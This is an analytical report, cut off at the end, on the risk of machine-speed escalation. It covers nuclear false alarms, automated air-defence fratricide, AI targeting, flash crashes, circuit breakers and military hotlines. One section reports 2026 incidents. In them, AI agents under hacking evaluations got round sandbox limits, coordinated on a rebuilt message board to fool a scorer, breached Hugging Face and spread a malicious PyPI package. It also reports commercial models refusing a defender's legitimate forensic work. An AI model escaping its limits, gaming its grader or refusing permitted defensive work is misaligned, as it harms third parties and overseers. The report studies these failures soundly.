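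Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, faced a similar decision on 26 September 1983. Relations were much worse by then, as a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov's computer reported the launch of one US missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he could not be certain. He later told interviewers that five missiles were too few for a real first strike and that ground radars had found nothing. He told the BBC that 23 minutes passed before he knew he was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile engines.

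In Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey argues that an autonomous system would have fired in Petrov's place. A system that relied only on the satellites would have, but one that needed radar confirmation would have waited. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted a warning of five missiles. Still, a programmer could easily leave out the sort of check Petrov made when he reasoned about how a real war would start.

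All these officers had several minutes and a second set of sensors. With either one missing, the outcomes might have been different.

### Aircraft mistaken for attackers

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf at 9:43 a.m. The admiral who gave permission did not know that the ship was in Iranian waters, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. At 9:47, with the fight still under way, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft, and headed towards the ship. The airliner was in the air for seven minutes. William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the official inquiry, Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), that Captain Will Rogers had less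 than five minutes to decide what to do after he learned of the possible threat. Rogers fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system collected accurate data on the airliner but could not identify aircraft types. A crew member labelled the contact an Iranian F-14 fighter after his equipment picked up a military identification signal. The signal may have come from a different aircraft, because the equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the airfield unless someone changed its setting by hand. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings.

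The last error was a crew member's report that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing past 13,000 feet. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. Crowe thought it unlikely that this report alone led Rogers to fire, given everything else that pointed to an attack.

Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported in 1988 that, according to leaks from the inquiry, the crew was to blame and Aegis was not. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible and considered Rogers's choice reasonable. *Machine Failing* (2024), by contrast, uses the shootdown as one of four cases to show how flaws in software development contribute to military accidents. One of Crowe's recommendations supports this view. He wanted the Navy to look into showing on the ship's large display whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The computer had the correct altitude,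 but a frightened crew had to work out the trend themselves, which suggests that a badly designed display can lose much of the time that a fast radar saves.

The Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, was more automated. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for decades, describes its two modes: semi-automatic, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot worked much lower, in airspace that friendly aircraft also used.

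The first aircraft it shot down was a British Tornado returning to base. The computer classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, apparently heading for the battery. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Both men on board the Tornado died.

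Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before firing, but they left the automatic mode on. On 2 April, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", which removed the last barrier and led to the loss of the US Navy jet described earlier.

By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft. He had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. After the war, a general asked how crews could stay vigilant through nearly 24 hours of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley's team concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared crews to supervise it. Automation bias was part of the problem, but the crews were also doing as they had been trained.

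*Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005) reports a third incident, in which a US jet fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. The border story opens in much the same way, with a radar lock leading to an attack on the radar, but in this incident both units were on the same side and the exchange went no further. Commanders later barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to The National Interest's *Fact*.

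### AI targeting in Ukraine and Iran

In Ukraine, AI has mostly steered drones at the end of their flight. A pilot chooses a target on a video screen, and software then guides the drone toward it, even if jamming has cut the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. A person still selects the target but may be unable to call off the attack. The software on the Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 also searched for targets.

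In the Iran war, AI has mainly been a decision aid. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision about what to strike. The command says it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Officers could spend longer than that on each decision, because many worked in parallel and had probably chosen a lot of the targets before the war. Neither statement includes how long anyone spent checking each recommendation, which would be the best measure of human control.

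Older automated weapons also still raise doubts. On 1 March 2026, air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait, according to US Central Command, which said all six crew members ejected safely. In New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems*, a veteran who had served in Kuwait found the incident puzzling. The article connects it to a dispute between Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the AI company Anthropic over fully automated weapons, but the mistaken shots alone do not show that AI was at fault.

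Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on these weapons, dates its latest update to January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot or set a minimum time for a decision. Sharkey objects that the appropriate level could be none. The wording allows this, although officials could reject such a weapon at review. The exemption for defensive systems is the most important part of the directive for flash wars, because these systems are the most likely to have only seconds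 to respond to an opponent's weapons.

### The cyber agents of 2026

Scharre expected a flash war to be most plausible in cyberspace. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board in five days, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

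The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they sought Hugging Face's files to help them fool the automated scorer. They worked on the assumption that the scorer would check how they had found their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face passwords and similar credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and by that afternoon another agent could run commands on them. The day after, agents had administrator-level control of several groups of machines, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Over 90 percent of the 533 agents on the board when the attack began quickly took part. Axios's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning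 shot* (2026) reported that people familiar with the case had told Bloomberg a human hacker would have needed weeks.

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). That is one every 20 to 25 seconds on average, a pace that a team of people could match for a while. The agents' advantage came from trying many routes at once, running without breaks, and sharing whatever worked. Unlike the millisecond exchanges in Velez-Green's scenario, their actions were slow enough for people to intervene, if they had understood what was happening.

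OpenAI had several chances to understand what the agents were doing. One team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, responders traced it to agents using the board, and staff on call decided that the test could continue. In early July, engineers rebuilt the software that the agents had been misusing. This erased the board, but agents built a new one on 8 July, the day the engineers finished the repair. That resembles Critch's robust agent-agnostic process, which can resume with different participants after an interruption.

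Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. In a September 2026 assessment, it described four incidents, involving seven test runs, in which its Claude models broke into real systems. In each run, a single copy of the model worked for 10 to 34 hours. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left a connection open. Anthropic found that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. One model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points.

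The most alarming run involved PyPI, a public library of Python software. The model uploaded a malicious package, and 15 real systems installed it before PyPI's automatic security system removed it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The security system acted much faster than any of the people involved in these cases.

| Activity | Began | Who noticed or stopped it | Delay |
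|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's malicious package on PyPI | When uploaded | PyPI's automatic security | About an hour |
| Agents running commands at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, which cut them off on 13 July | About two days |
| The same attack, as seen from OpenAI | 11 July | OpenAI, which connected it to its agents on 20 July | Nine days |
| OpenAI agents using a message board | 12 May | An OpenAI team, in late May | About two weeks |
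| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | Anthropic, on 24 July | About three months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | About seven months |

Hugging Face noticed the attack relatively quickly because it used AI to sort its security alerts. It also used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But the first commercial models it tried refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so the company switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company also changed its alert system so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

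The victims of these attacks blocked the intruders and replaced passwords, but none struck back. The cases show that software can attack at a speed and scale that people fail to notice, but not that two automated systems would escalate against each other.

The break-in at Hugging Face suggests what might happen if a victim hacked back automatically. The agents had launched much of their attack from a computer that belonged to a customer of Modal, another technology company, so an automatic counterattack could have hit a bystander. Hugging Face also did not know whose agents they were when it announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI made the connection only four days later. A government that retaliated within seconds would have to do so without knowing whose agents had attacked it. If it hit a computer that belonged to a third country, it could bring that country into the conflict.

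### How often wars start this way

History gives some reason to doubt that machines will start wars by mistake. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (1995) found that only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, about 4 percent, were pre-emptive, meaning that one side attacked mainly because it expected the other to attack very soon. This is the fear that Schelling modelled. The three were the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Reiter argued that attacking first is politically damaging, since the attacker looks like the aggressor, and that leaders who fear an attack usually prefer to wait.

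The historian Marc Trachtenberg is sceptical about accidental wars in general. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, Trachtenberg (1990) argued that Europe's leaders understood quite well that mobilising their armies would probably mean war, and chose to do it anyway. The war that followed is the usual example of an accidental one, supposedly forced on those leaders by military timetables.

In *Emerging Technology and Intra-War Escalation Risks*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2019) concluded from Cold War evidence that new technology is rarely an independent cause of escalation. Governments more often decide on a strategy that calls for escalation and then look for weapons that make it possible.

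The weapons cases fit this argument fairly well, because people had made the important decisions well before the accidents. After a missile attack on one of its ships, the Stark, and before the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy told its captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. The Army kept using Patriot's automatic mode because it liked the results of the 1991 Gulf War.

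But a cause can make a large difference even when its effect depends on policy. If Rogers had had ten more minutes under the same rules, Flight 655 would have flown past the ship. Both the technology and the rules contributed to the shootdown, so changing either one might have saved the passengers.

The stronger reply to Reiter and Trachtenberg is that nearly all their evidence comes from crises that left leaders hours or days to reconsider. Even the three pre-emptive wars developed slowly enough for a government to change its mind. In 1914, more than five weeks passed between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and Britain's entry into the war. China's leaders debated for weeks before sending troops into Korea, and the crisis before the 1967 war lasted about three weeks. If leaders avoided other such wars because they had time to consider the consequences, the record is weak evidence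 about a conflict in which they have no time.

Having time to decide also helped after some of the accidents. Iran did not answer the destruction of Flight 655 with a major attack on US forces, and about two weeks later it accepted a United Nations ceasefire plan for its war with Iraq. Pakistan also held back after India accidentally fired a missile into its territory in 2022. Automated defences programmed to retaliate at once would have removed the option of holding back.

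This reply does not fully answer the objection. Governments know that speed is dangerous, and their reluctance to start wars may also make them reluctant to give machines the authority to do so. Reiter's finding is more reassuring about decisions leaders keep for themselves, such as nuclear launch, than about air defences and cyber weapons, where officers have often already delegated the first response.

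The figure of three in 67 is the share of wars that were pre-emptive, not the chance that a frightening crisis will end in war. Estimating that chance would also require counting the crises that ended peacefully, and there are very few of those with automated forces on both sides. Even if 30 such crises had passed without a war, the risk in each could still be 5 percent, because at that level of risk a run of 30 peaceful outcomes would happen about one time in five.

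### Missing cases and secret records

The false alarms that historians can study all ended well. If one had ended in nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write about it, and certainly fewer records. This makes past success a poor guide to the risk. If the three longer alarms of 1979 and 1980 and Petrov's alarm each had a 1 percent chance of starting a war, all four would end peacefully 96 percent of the time. At 10 percent each, they would still do so 66 percent of the time. Four good outcomes therefore don't distinguish well between a small risk and a large one.

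For weapons, the bias probably runs the other way, with the famous accidents making these systems look worse than they are. Shooting down a passenger airliner leads to a long inquiry, while a battery that correctly holds its fire leaves little record. Hawley's figure of two in 11 is useful because it includes the engagements that did not hit friendly aircraft, though it still leaves out the times when crews decided not to fire.

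Secrecy makes both problems worse. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him. If so, many never became public. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that the Pentagon should be honest internally but make its repairs "with a minimum of publicity". The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980* describes how, decades later, most of the agencies that a researcher asked for records of the alarm said they had none. The first small release took nearly two years. Soviet records are even harder to obtain, so researchers can rarely compare a false alarm on one side with what the other side saw at the time.

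The 2026 cyber incidents are better documented. The companies published timelines within weeks or months, and OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts of its agents' actions and reasoning. But Anthropic's first search missed one incident. In a second search, covering about 481 million transcripts, the company found no others as serious. Militaries that use similar agents have much less reason to publish what they find. If one of these agents broke into a rival's network by mistake, perhaps only the two governments would know, or just one of them.

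## What flash crashes and trading halts show

Markets are the best-documented case of rival automated systems interacting at machine speed, because exchanges log the time, price and accounts of every trade and regulators can demand the logs. Most of the evidence concerns fairly simple trading programs. AI agents don't appear to have played a documented part in any market crash of 2026, so it is unclear whether they would make crashes better or worse.

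### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

A flash crash is a sudden market collapse, driven largely by automated trading, that usually reverses within minutes or hours. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash of 6 May 2010 and released their findings on 30 September that year, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main findings and adds a study of individual trading accounts.

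At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used an algorithm set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

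Under the 9 percent rule, the algorithm's own sales could cause it to sell more. When fast traders bought contracts from it and resold them, each resale added to the volume, and higher volume made the algorithm sell faster. If each contract changed hands ten times, the algorithm would sell another 0.9 contracts for each one it had sold. If each changed hands twelve times, it would sell another 1.08. Selling accelerates when this number is above 1, the same threshold as in the exchange of blows between two armies.

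By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Arbitrageurs bought some of these cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, the E-mini lost more than 5 percent. In the last 14 seconds, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. They were mostly passing the same contracts around, which the regulators' staff compared to a game of hot potato. By then, orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the morning's level.

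At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades until it reopened the market with an auction. Prices steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had started.

Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. Trading firms had switched off their systems to check whether the prices were real, which left few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level, some at a penny. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

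The causes of the crash are still in dispute. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large E-mini orders that he never meant to carry out, on the day of the crash and on many others. He pleaded guilty the next year, but it is hard to say how much his orders contributed to the crash.

### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had data on all of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini that day and on the three days before. They classified the 16 most active short-term intermediaries as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts made up about 34 percent of trading volume on the earlier days and 29 percent on the day of the crash.

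High-frequency traders neither started the 2010 flash crash nor behaved very differently during it. As the price fell, their trading had much the same statistical relationship to price changes as on the days before. But together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, a small fraction of the 75,000 in the order to sell. When they had bought about as much as they were willing to hold, they sold. Shortly before the trading pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further.

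Their normal strategy may also have made prices move faster. On the calmer days, they accounted for about 34 percent of the selling that accepted a buyer's posted price. Just before the price dropped one step, their share rose to 55 percent, so they tended to take the last offers to buy at the higher price before slower traders could withdraw them.

These findings fit the border story, though the trigger in 2010 was much larger than a stray drone. While prices fell, longer-term investors as a group sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought.

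### Measuring feedback with the branching ratio

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, tried to measure how much of a market's activity is a reaction to itself. They used a model that seismologists apply to earthquakes and their aftershocks. The events they counted were changes in the E-mini's mid-price, which is halfway between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. In the model, the expected rate of price changes at time t is

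λ(t) = μ + nβ Σ e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

The constant μ is the rate at which outside causes, such as news, move the price. Each earlier price change, at time tᵢ, temporarily raises the rate, and β sets how quickly this effect fades. The branching ratio n is the average number of further price changes that each one directly triggers. Those trigger others in turn, so a price change with an outside cause leads on average to 1/(1 − n) price changes in total, including itself. That is about 1.4 changes if n is 0.3, 4 if n is 0.75 and 20 if n is 0.95. If n is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit.

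Filimonov and Sornette estimated that n was about 0.3 from 1998 to early 2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, a rise they attributed to algorithmic trading. At the worst moment of the 2010 crash, n reached 0.95. Prices had fallen by a similar amount on 27 April 2010, after a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, but n had stayed within its normal range. This suggests that the April fall was caused mostly by news and the crash mostly by feedback.

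*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) disputed the long-term rise in the ratio. Filimonov and Sornette had fitted their model to windows of 10 to 30 minutes, so they missed reactions that took longer. When Hardiman and colleagues allowed for these, they found a ratio close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. They then created artificial data with a ratio of exactly 1 and reaction times that shortened over the years. The original method gave a ratio for these data that was below 1 and rising, much like Filimonov and Sornette's result, because more of the feedback fell within half an hour while the total stayed the same.

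In their reply, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), Filimonov and Sornette found that estimates over long windows can be too high. If outside events become more frequent for a while, the model can count the extra activity as feedback and give a ratio near 1 when the true value is 0. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) used a simpler method and again put the ratio at 1. But *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) confirmed that estimates come out too high when the model ignores changes in outside activity over a few tens of minutes.

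The level of n therefore remains uncertain, but both groups found that short-term feedback had grown. According to Hardiman and colleagues, automation made reactions faster but not stronger overall. Faster reactions could still be dangerous, as in the models of escalation, because they leave people less time to stop a bad sequence. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of crash risk, because the model treats all price changes alike. A burst of small rises and falls that cancel out can produce as high a ratio as a collapse.

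### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges offer a more direct way to measure feedback. Many of their customers trade perpetual futures, which are bets on a price with no expiry date, using mostly borrowed money. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to take a $10,000 position. A 10 percent fall in price would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange's software might close the position after a 9 percent fall. This forced sale, called a liquidation, lowers the price and may trigger the liquidation of another trader's position.

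On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened China with new tariffs, this process led to the largest wave of crypto liquidations on record. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) studied the wave on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every forced sale. In the first half hour, $100 million of forced selling lowered the price by about 0.33 percent, and a fall of that size forced about another $20 million of sales. The branching ratio was therefore about 0.2, and it stayed at or below that level throughout.

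A ratio of 0.2 makes the total only 1.25 times as large as the initial shock. Garcia Seuma concluded that the crash was severe because the shock was large, many traders held positions exposed to it and other buyers withdrew. About 88 percent of the forced selling came in the first 30 minutes. A machine-speed disaster can therefore happen without a runaway spiral. A country whose air defences all misread the same signal at once could do enormous damage even if the other side's replies quickly died away.

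The exchange's rules also held the ratio down. A backstop fund took over 63 percent of the positions due for forced sale, so those sales never reached the open market. In the worst minute, it took $576 million out of $641 million. Garcia Seuma predicts a higher ratio on exchanges without such a fund. Hyperliquid's prices also depend on what happens at other exchanges, so feedback across the whole market could have been stronger than 0.2. That figure isn't comparable with Filimonov and Sornette's, because it measures forced sales in dollars instead of price changes.

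When even the backstop was not enough, Hyperliquid closed winning traders' positions and used their gains to cover other traders' losses. Chitra reports that it closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that the closures were concentrated in a five-minute window. Chitra estimates that the winners gave up between $45 million and $52 million more than necessary. These closures are irreversible by design, so nobody could cancel them the way stock exchanges cancelled trades in 2010.

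Filimonov and Sornette hoped that the branching ratio could warn of a crash, because on 6 May 2010 it was already unusually high at 2:30 p.m. But Garcia Seuma's companion study, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), examined seven crypto crashes and found no warning signal that worked for all of them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A single firm's software can also run out of control without a rival triggering it. Knight Capital handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012, its technicians installed new code on the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the exchanges, but one technician missed a server. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what followed.

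The eighth server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had made the function stop once it filled an order, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and didn't retest the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on. When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending out copies of them. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

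Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. Staff could see the position growing but couldn't tell why. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers fail too.

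Scharre's measure of damage potential fits this case well. Each order was small, but the system repeated the mistake for 45 minutes before anyone could correct it. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved more than 10 percent. Exchanges cancelled the trades in only six stocks, so Knight bore most of the loss. The wider market was barely affected, probably because Knight was buying some stocks while selling others and its rivals were willing to take the other side.

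Knight had broken an SEC rule from November 2010 that requires brokers to put automatic limits on their own orders. Each firm can follow this rule without waiting for its competitors, so it is more relevant to a military than most market safeguards are.

### Do circuit breakers work?

Circuit breakers are rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too far or too fast. US exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987, but the market did not fall far enough on 6 May 2010 to trigger the market-wide halt. Two weeks later, the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks.

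The permanent version, known as limit up-limit down, began in 2013. For most large stocks, it prevents trades more than 5 percent above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. The rule would have blocked the penny trades of 2010. But on 24 August 2015, it caused nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Some funds stopped trading while the shares they owned did not, so arbitrageurs could not keep the funds' prices in line with the value of those shares.

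Separate rules halt the whole US market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, and again at 13 percent. The index triggered the first halt four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. It never reached the second threshold, although on three of those four days it closed below the level at which trading had stopped. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market. This is plausible, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

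China's experience was much worse. From the start of 2016, a 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index hit both thresholds. On 7 January it hit both within half an hour of the market opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening.

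Many observers blamed the "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell because a halt is approaching. Someone who needs to sell by the end of the day has good reason to do so when the market is down 6 percent if trading may stop for the day at 7 percent. China's thresholds made this especially likely because, after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would leave traders unable to sell.

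Research on the magnet effect is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they neared the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower limit, where a panic would show. Hautsch and Horvath (2019) studied the pauses that US exchanges introduced after the flash crash and found that traders changed their behaviour when they expected one. The pauses helped prices reach a new level, but volatility and trading costs rose afterwards.

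The five-second pause of 2010 is perhaps the most encouraging case, and it may have worked partly because few traders expected it. But it was a single event, and the selling pressure might have been about to ease anyway, so the recovery alone doesn't prove that the pause caused it.

### Where the comparison with war breaks down

The most obvious objection, made by Scharre, is that war has no referee to call a time-out. The Chicago exchange could stop all E-mini trading because every trade passed through its computers, whereas two armies at war share no such system. Even in finance, a halt works less well when trading is spread over many places, as happened when funds were paused in August 2015. Crypto is closer to war in this respect, since no authority can halt all the exchanges at once.

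Traders on an exchange also share rules that set out what counts as an order, when a pause will begin and how the market will reopen. Rival forces have not agreed on whether jamming a radar is a warning or an attack.

A third difference is that exchanges can reverse trades. They cancelled more than 20,000 after the flash crash, and even when they let losses stand, as with most of Knight's, people can later be compensated with money. Nobody could undo the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. A halt after the first exchange of missiles would limit the harm, but the deaths would still give both governments a reason to keep fighting.

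Motives matter at least as much. Traders want the market to reopen because they make their living from it. A very low price also attracts buyers looking for a profit, and their buying pushes it back up. War has less of this correction. If one side's defences collapse, the other may see a chance to attack, and a pause may give it time to reload.

Flash crashes are more useful for explaining how a flash war might start than for predicting how it would end. Ordinary automated rules can combine to collapse a market within minutes, and staff may misunderstand the collapse while it is happening. But the markets' recoveries depended on conditions that armies mostly lack.

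### Brakes one military could use alone

| Market brake | Military equivalent | Can one side use it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic cap on a firm's orders | Cap on shots fired without a new human order | Yes |
| Check of outgoing orders against customers' orders | Check of launches against confirmed targets | Yes |
| Second technician to review new code | Independent review before each software update | Yes |
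| Limits on how far a price may move | Ban on automatic fire beyond a set line | Yes |
| Backstop fund that absorbs losses | Spare and dispersed forces that can survive a first blow | Yes, at a high cost |
| Halt for the whole market | Ceasefire | No |
| Cancelled trades | Compensation or an apology | Only in part |

A cap that one country sets on its own software can limit both sides' fire. Suppose Country A's software may launch at most 10 missiles an hour without a human order, and Country B's software launches 1.5 missiles for each one it launches. A's automated launches can then trigger at most 15 missiles from B in that hour, however fast the computers are. Without the cap, the two systems might keep firing until both arsenals were empty.

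Velez-Green's warning about stopping alone still applies. If B learned of the cap, it could send 11 drones. A could reduce this risk by letting its batteries shoot down any number of incoming missiles but requiring a person's approval before they fire at launch sites across the border. This would keep A's response ratio low without leaving its troops undefended.

Brakes of this kind suit armies better than markets in one way. When trading firms switched off their systems in May 2010, the market lost buyers and prices fell further, whereas a battery that stops firing gives the other side less to react to. But the brake has to be part of the weapon's control system. Knight had a limit too, but it wasn't built into the trading system, and staff watched the firm's position grow to more than 3,000 times that limit.

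### Sudden crashes and slow drift

Flash crashes provide little evidence about the slow loss of control in flash-economy drift. In a crash, prices visibly fall, and the remedy is obvious because everyone knows roughly what prices were half an hour earlier. In Critch's story, most people grow richer for about a year. A circuit breaker triggered by falling prices would never activate, and regulators would have no agreed earlier state of the economy to restore. Measuring a branching ratio over minutes, or even months, would also fail to detect a slow change in who makes the decisions.

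The growth of automated trading is a closer parallel than any of the crashes. Filimonov and Sornette cite estimates that high-frequency trading made up less than 10 percent of US share orders in the early 2000s and more than 60 percent of trading in 2009. Firms adopted it one at a time, mostly within the rules, and there was no single day when machines took over. Regulators understood some of its dangers only after the flash crash exposed them.

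Yet people kept control of the stock market. Regulators already supervised the exchanges that handled the trades, so they could still impose limit up-limit down and require firms to cap their own orders. The automated firms in the flash economy deal directly with one another, so regulators would have no exchange to halt and would first have to find out who was trading with whom.

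## How military hotlines and confidence-building measures have performed

No regulator can suspend a war, so rival governments have had to set up their own ways to restrain escalation. A hotline is a standing direct link between named authorities on two sides, for use in a crisis. A confidence-building measure is a usually voluntary step, such as advance notice of a missile test, that makes rivals' actions easier to read. Militaries have long used both, with some successes, but several hotline calls have gone unanswered.

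### The Washington-Moscow link

During the Cuban missile crisis, US officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a message of about 3,000 words from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing a settlement. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled handing his coded cables to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle and hoping he would ride straight to the office. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link.

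The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated the message. The machines encrypted messages with single-use keys, so neither government had to reveal its regular codes. At about 66 words a minute, Khrushchev's message would have taken 45 minutes to send.

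Officials chose text over voice because a leader woken at night might say something rash or misjudge the other's tone, and an interpreter would have only one chance to get a phrase right. With a written message, either leader could study it with advisers before answering. Text was slower than a telephone call, but that mattered little in crises that lasted for days.

The first message on the Washington-Moscow hotline, sent on 30 August 1963, was the sentence about the quick brown fox, followed by the ten digits. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that it used every letter and number key on the machine. Operators have tested the link every day since, or every hour according to *In case of emergency the Washington Moscow hotline turns 50*, so both sides know it works. KSL reported that the American staff also exchange daily greetings with their Russian counterparts.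 A contractor ran the link for five years for only $8.4 million.

### Two Middle Eastern wars

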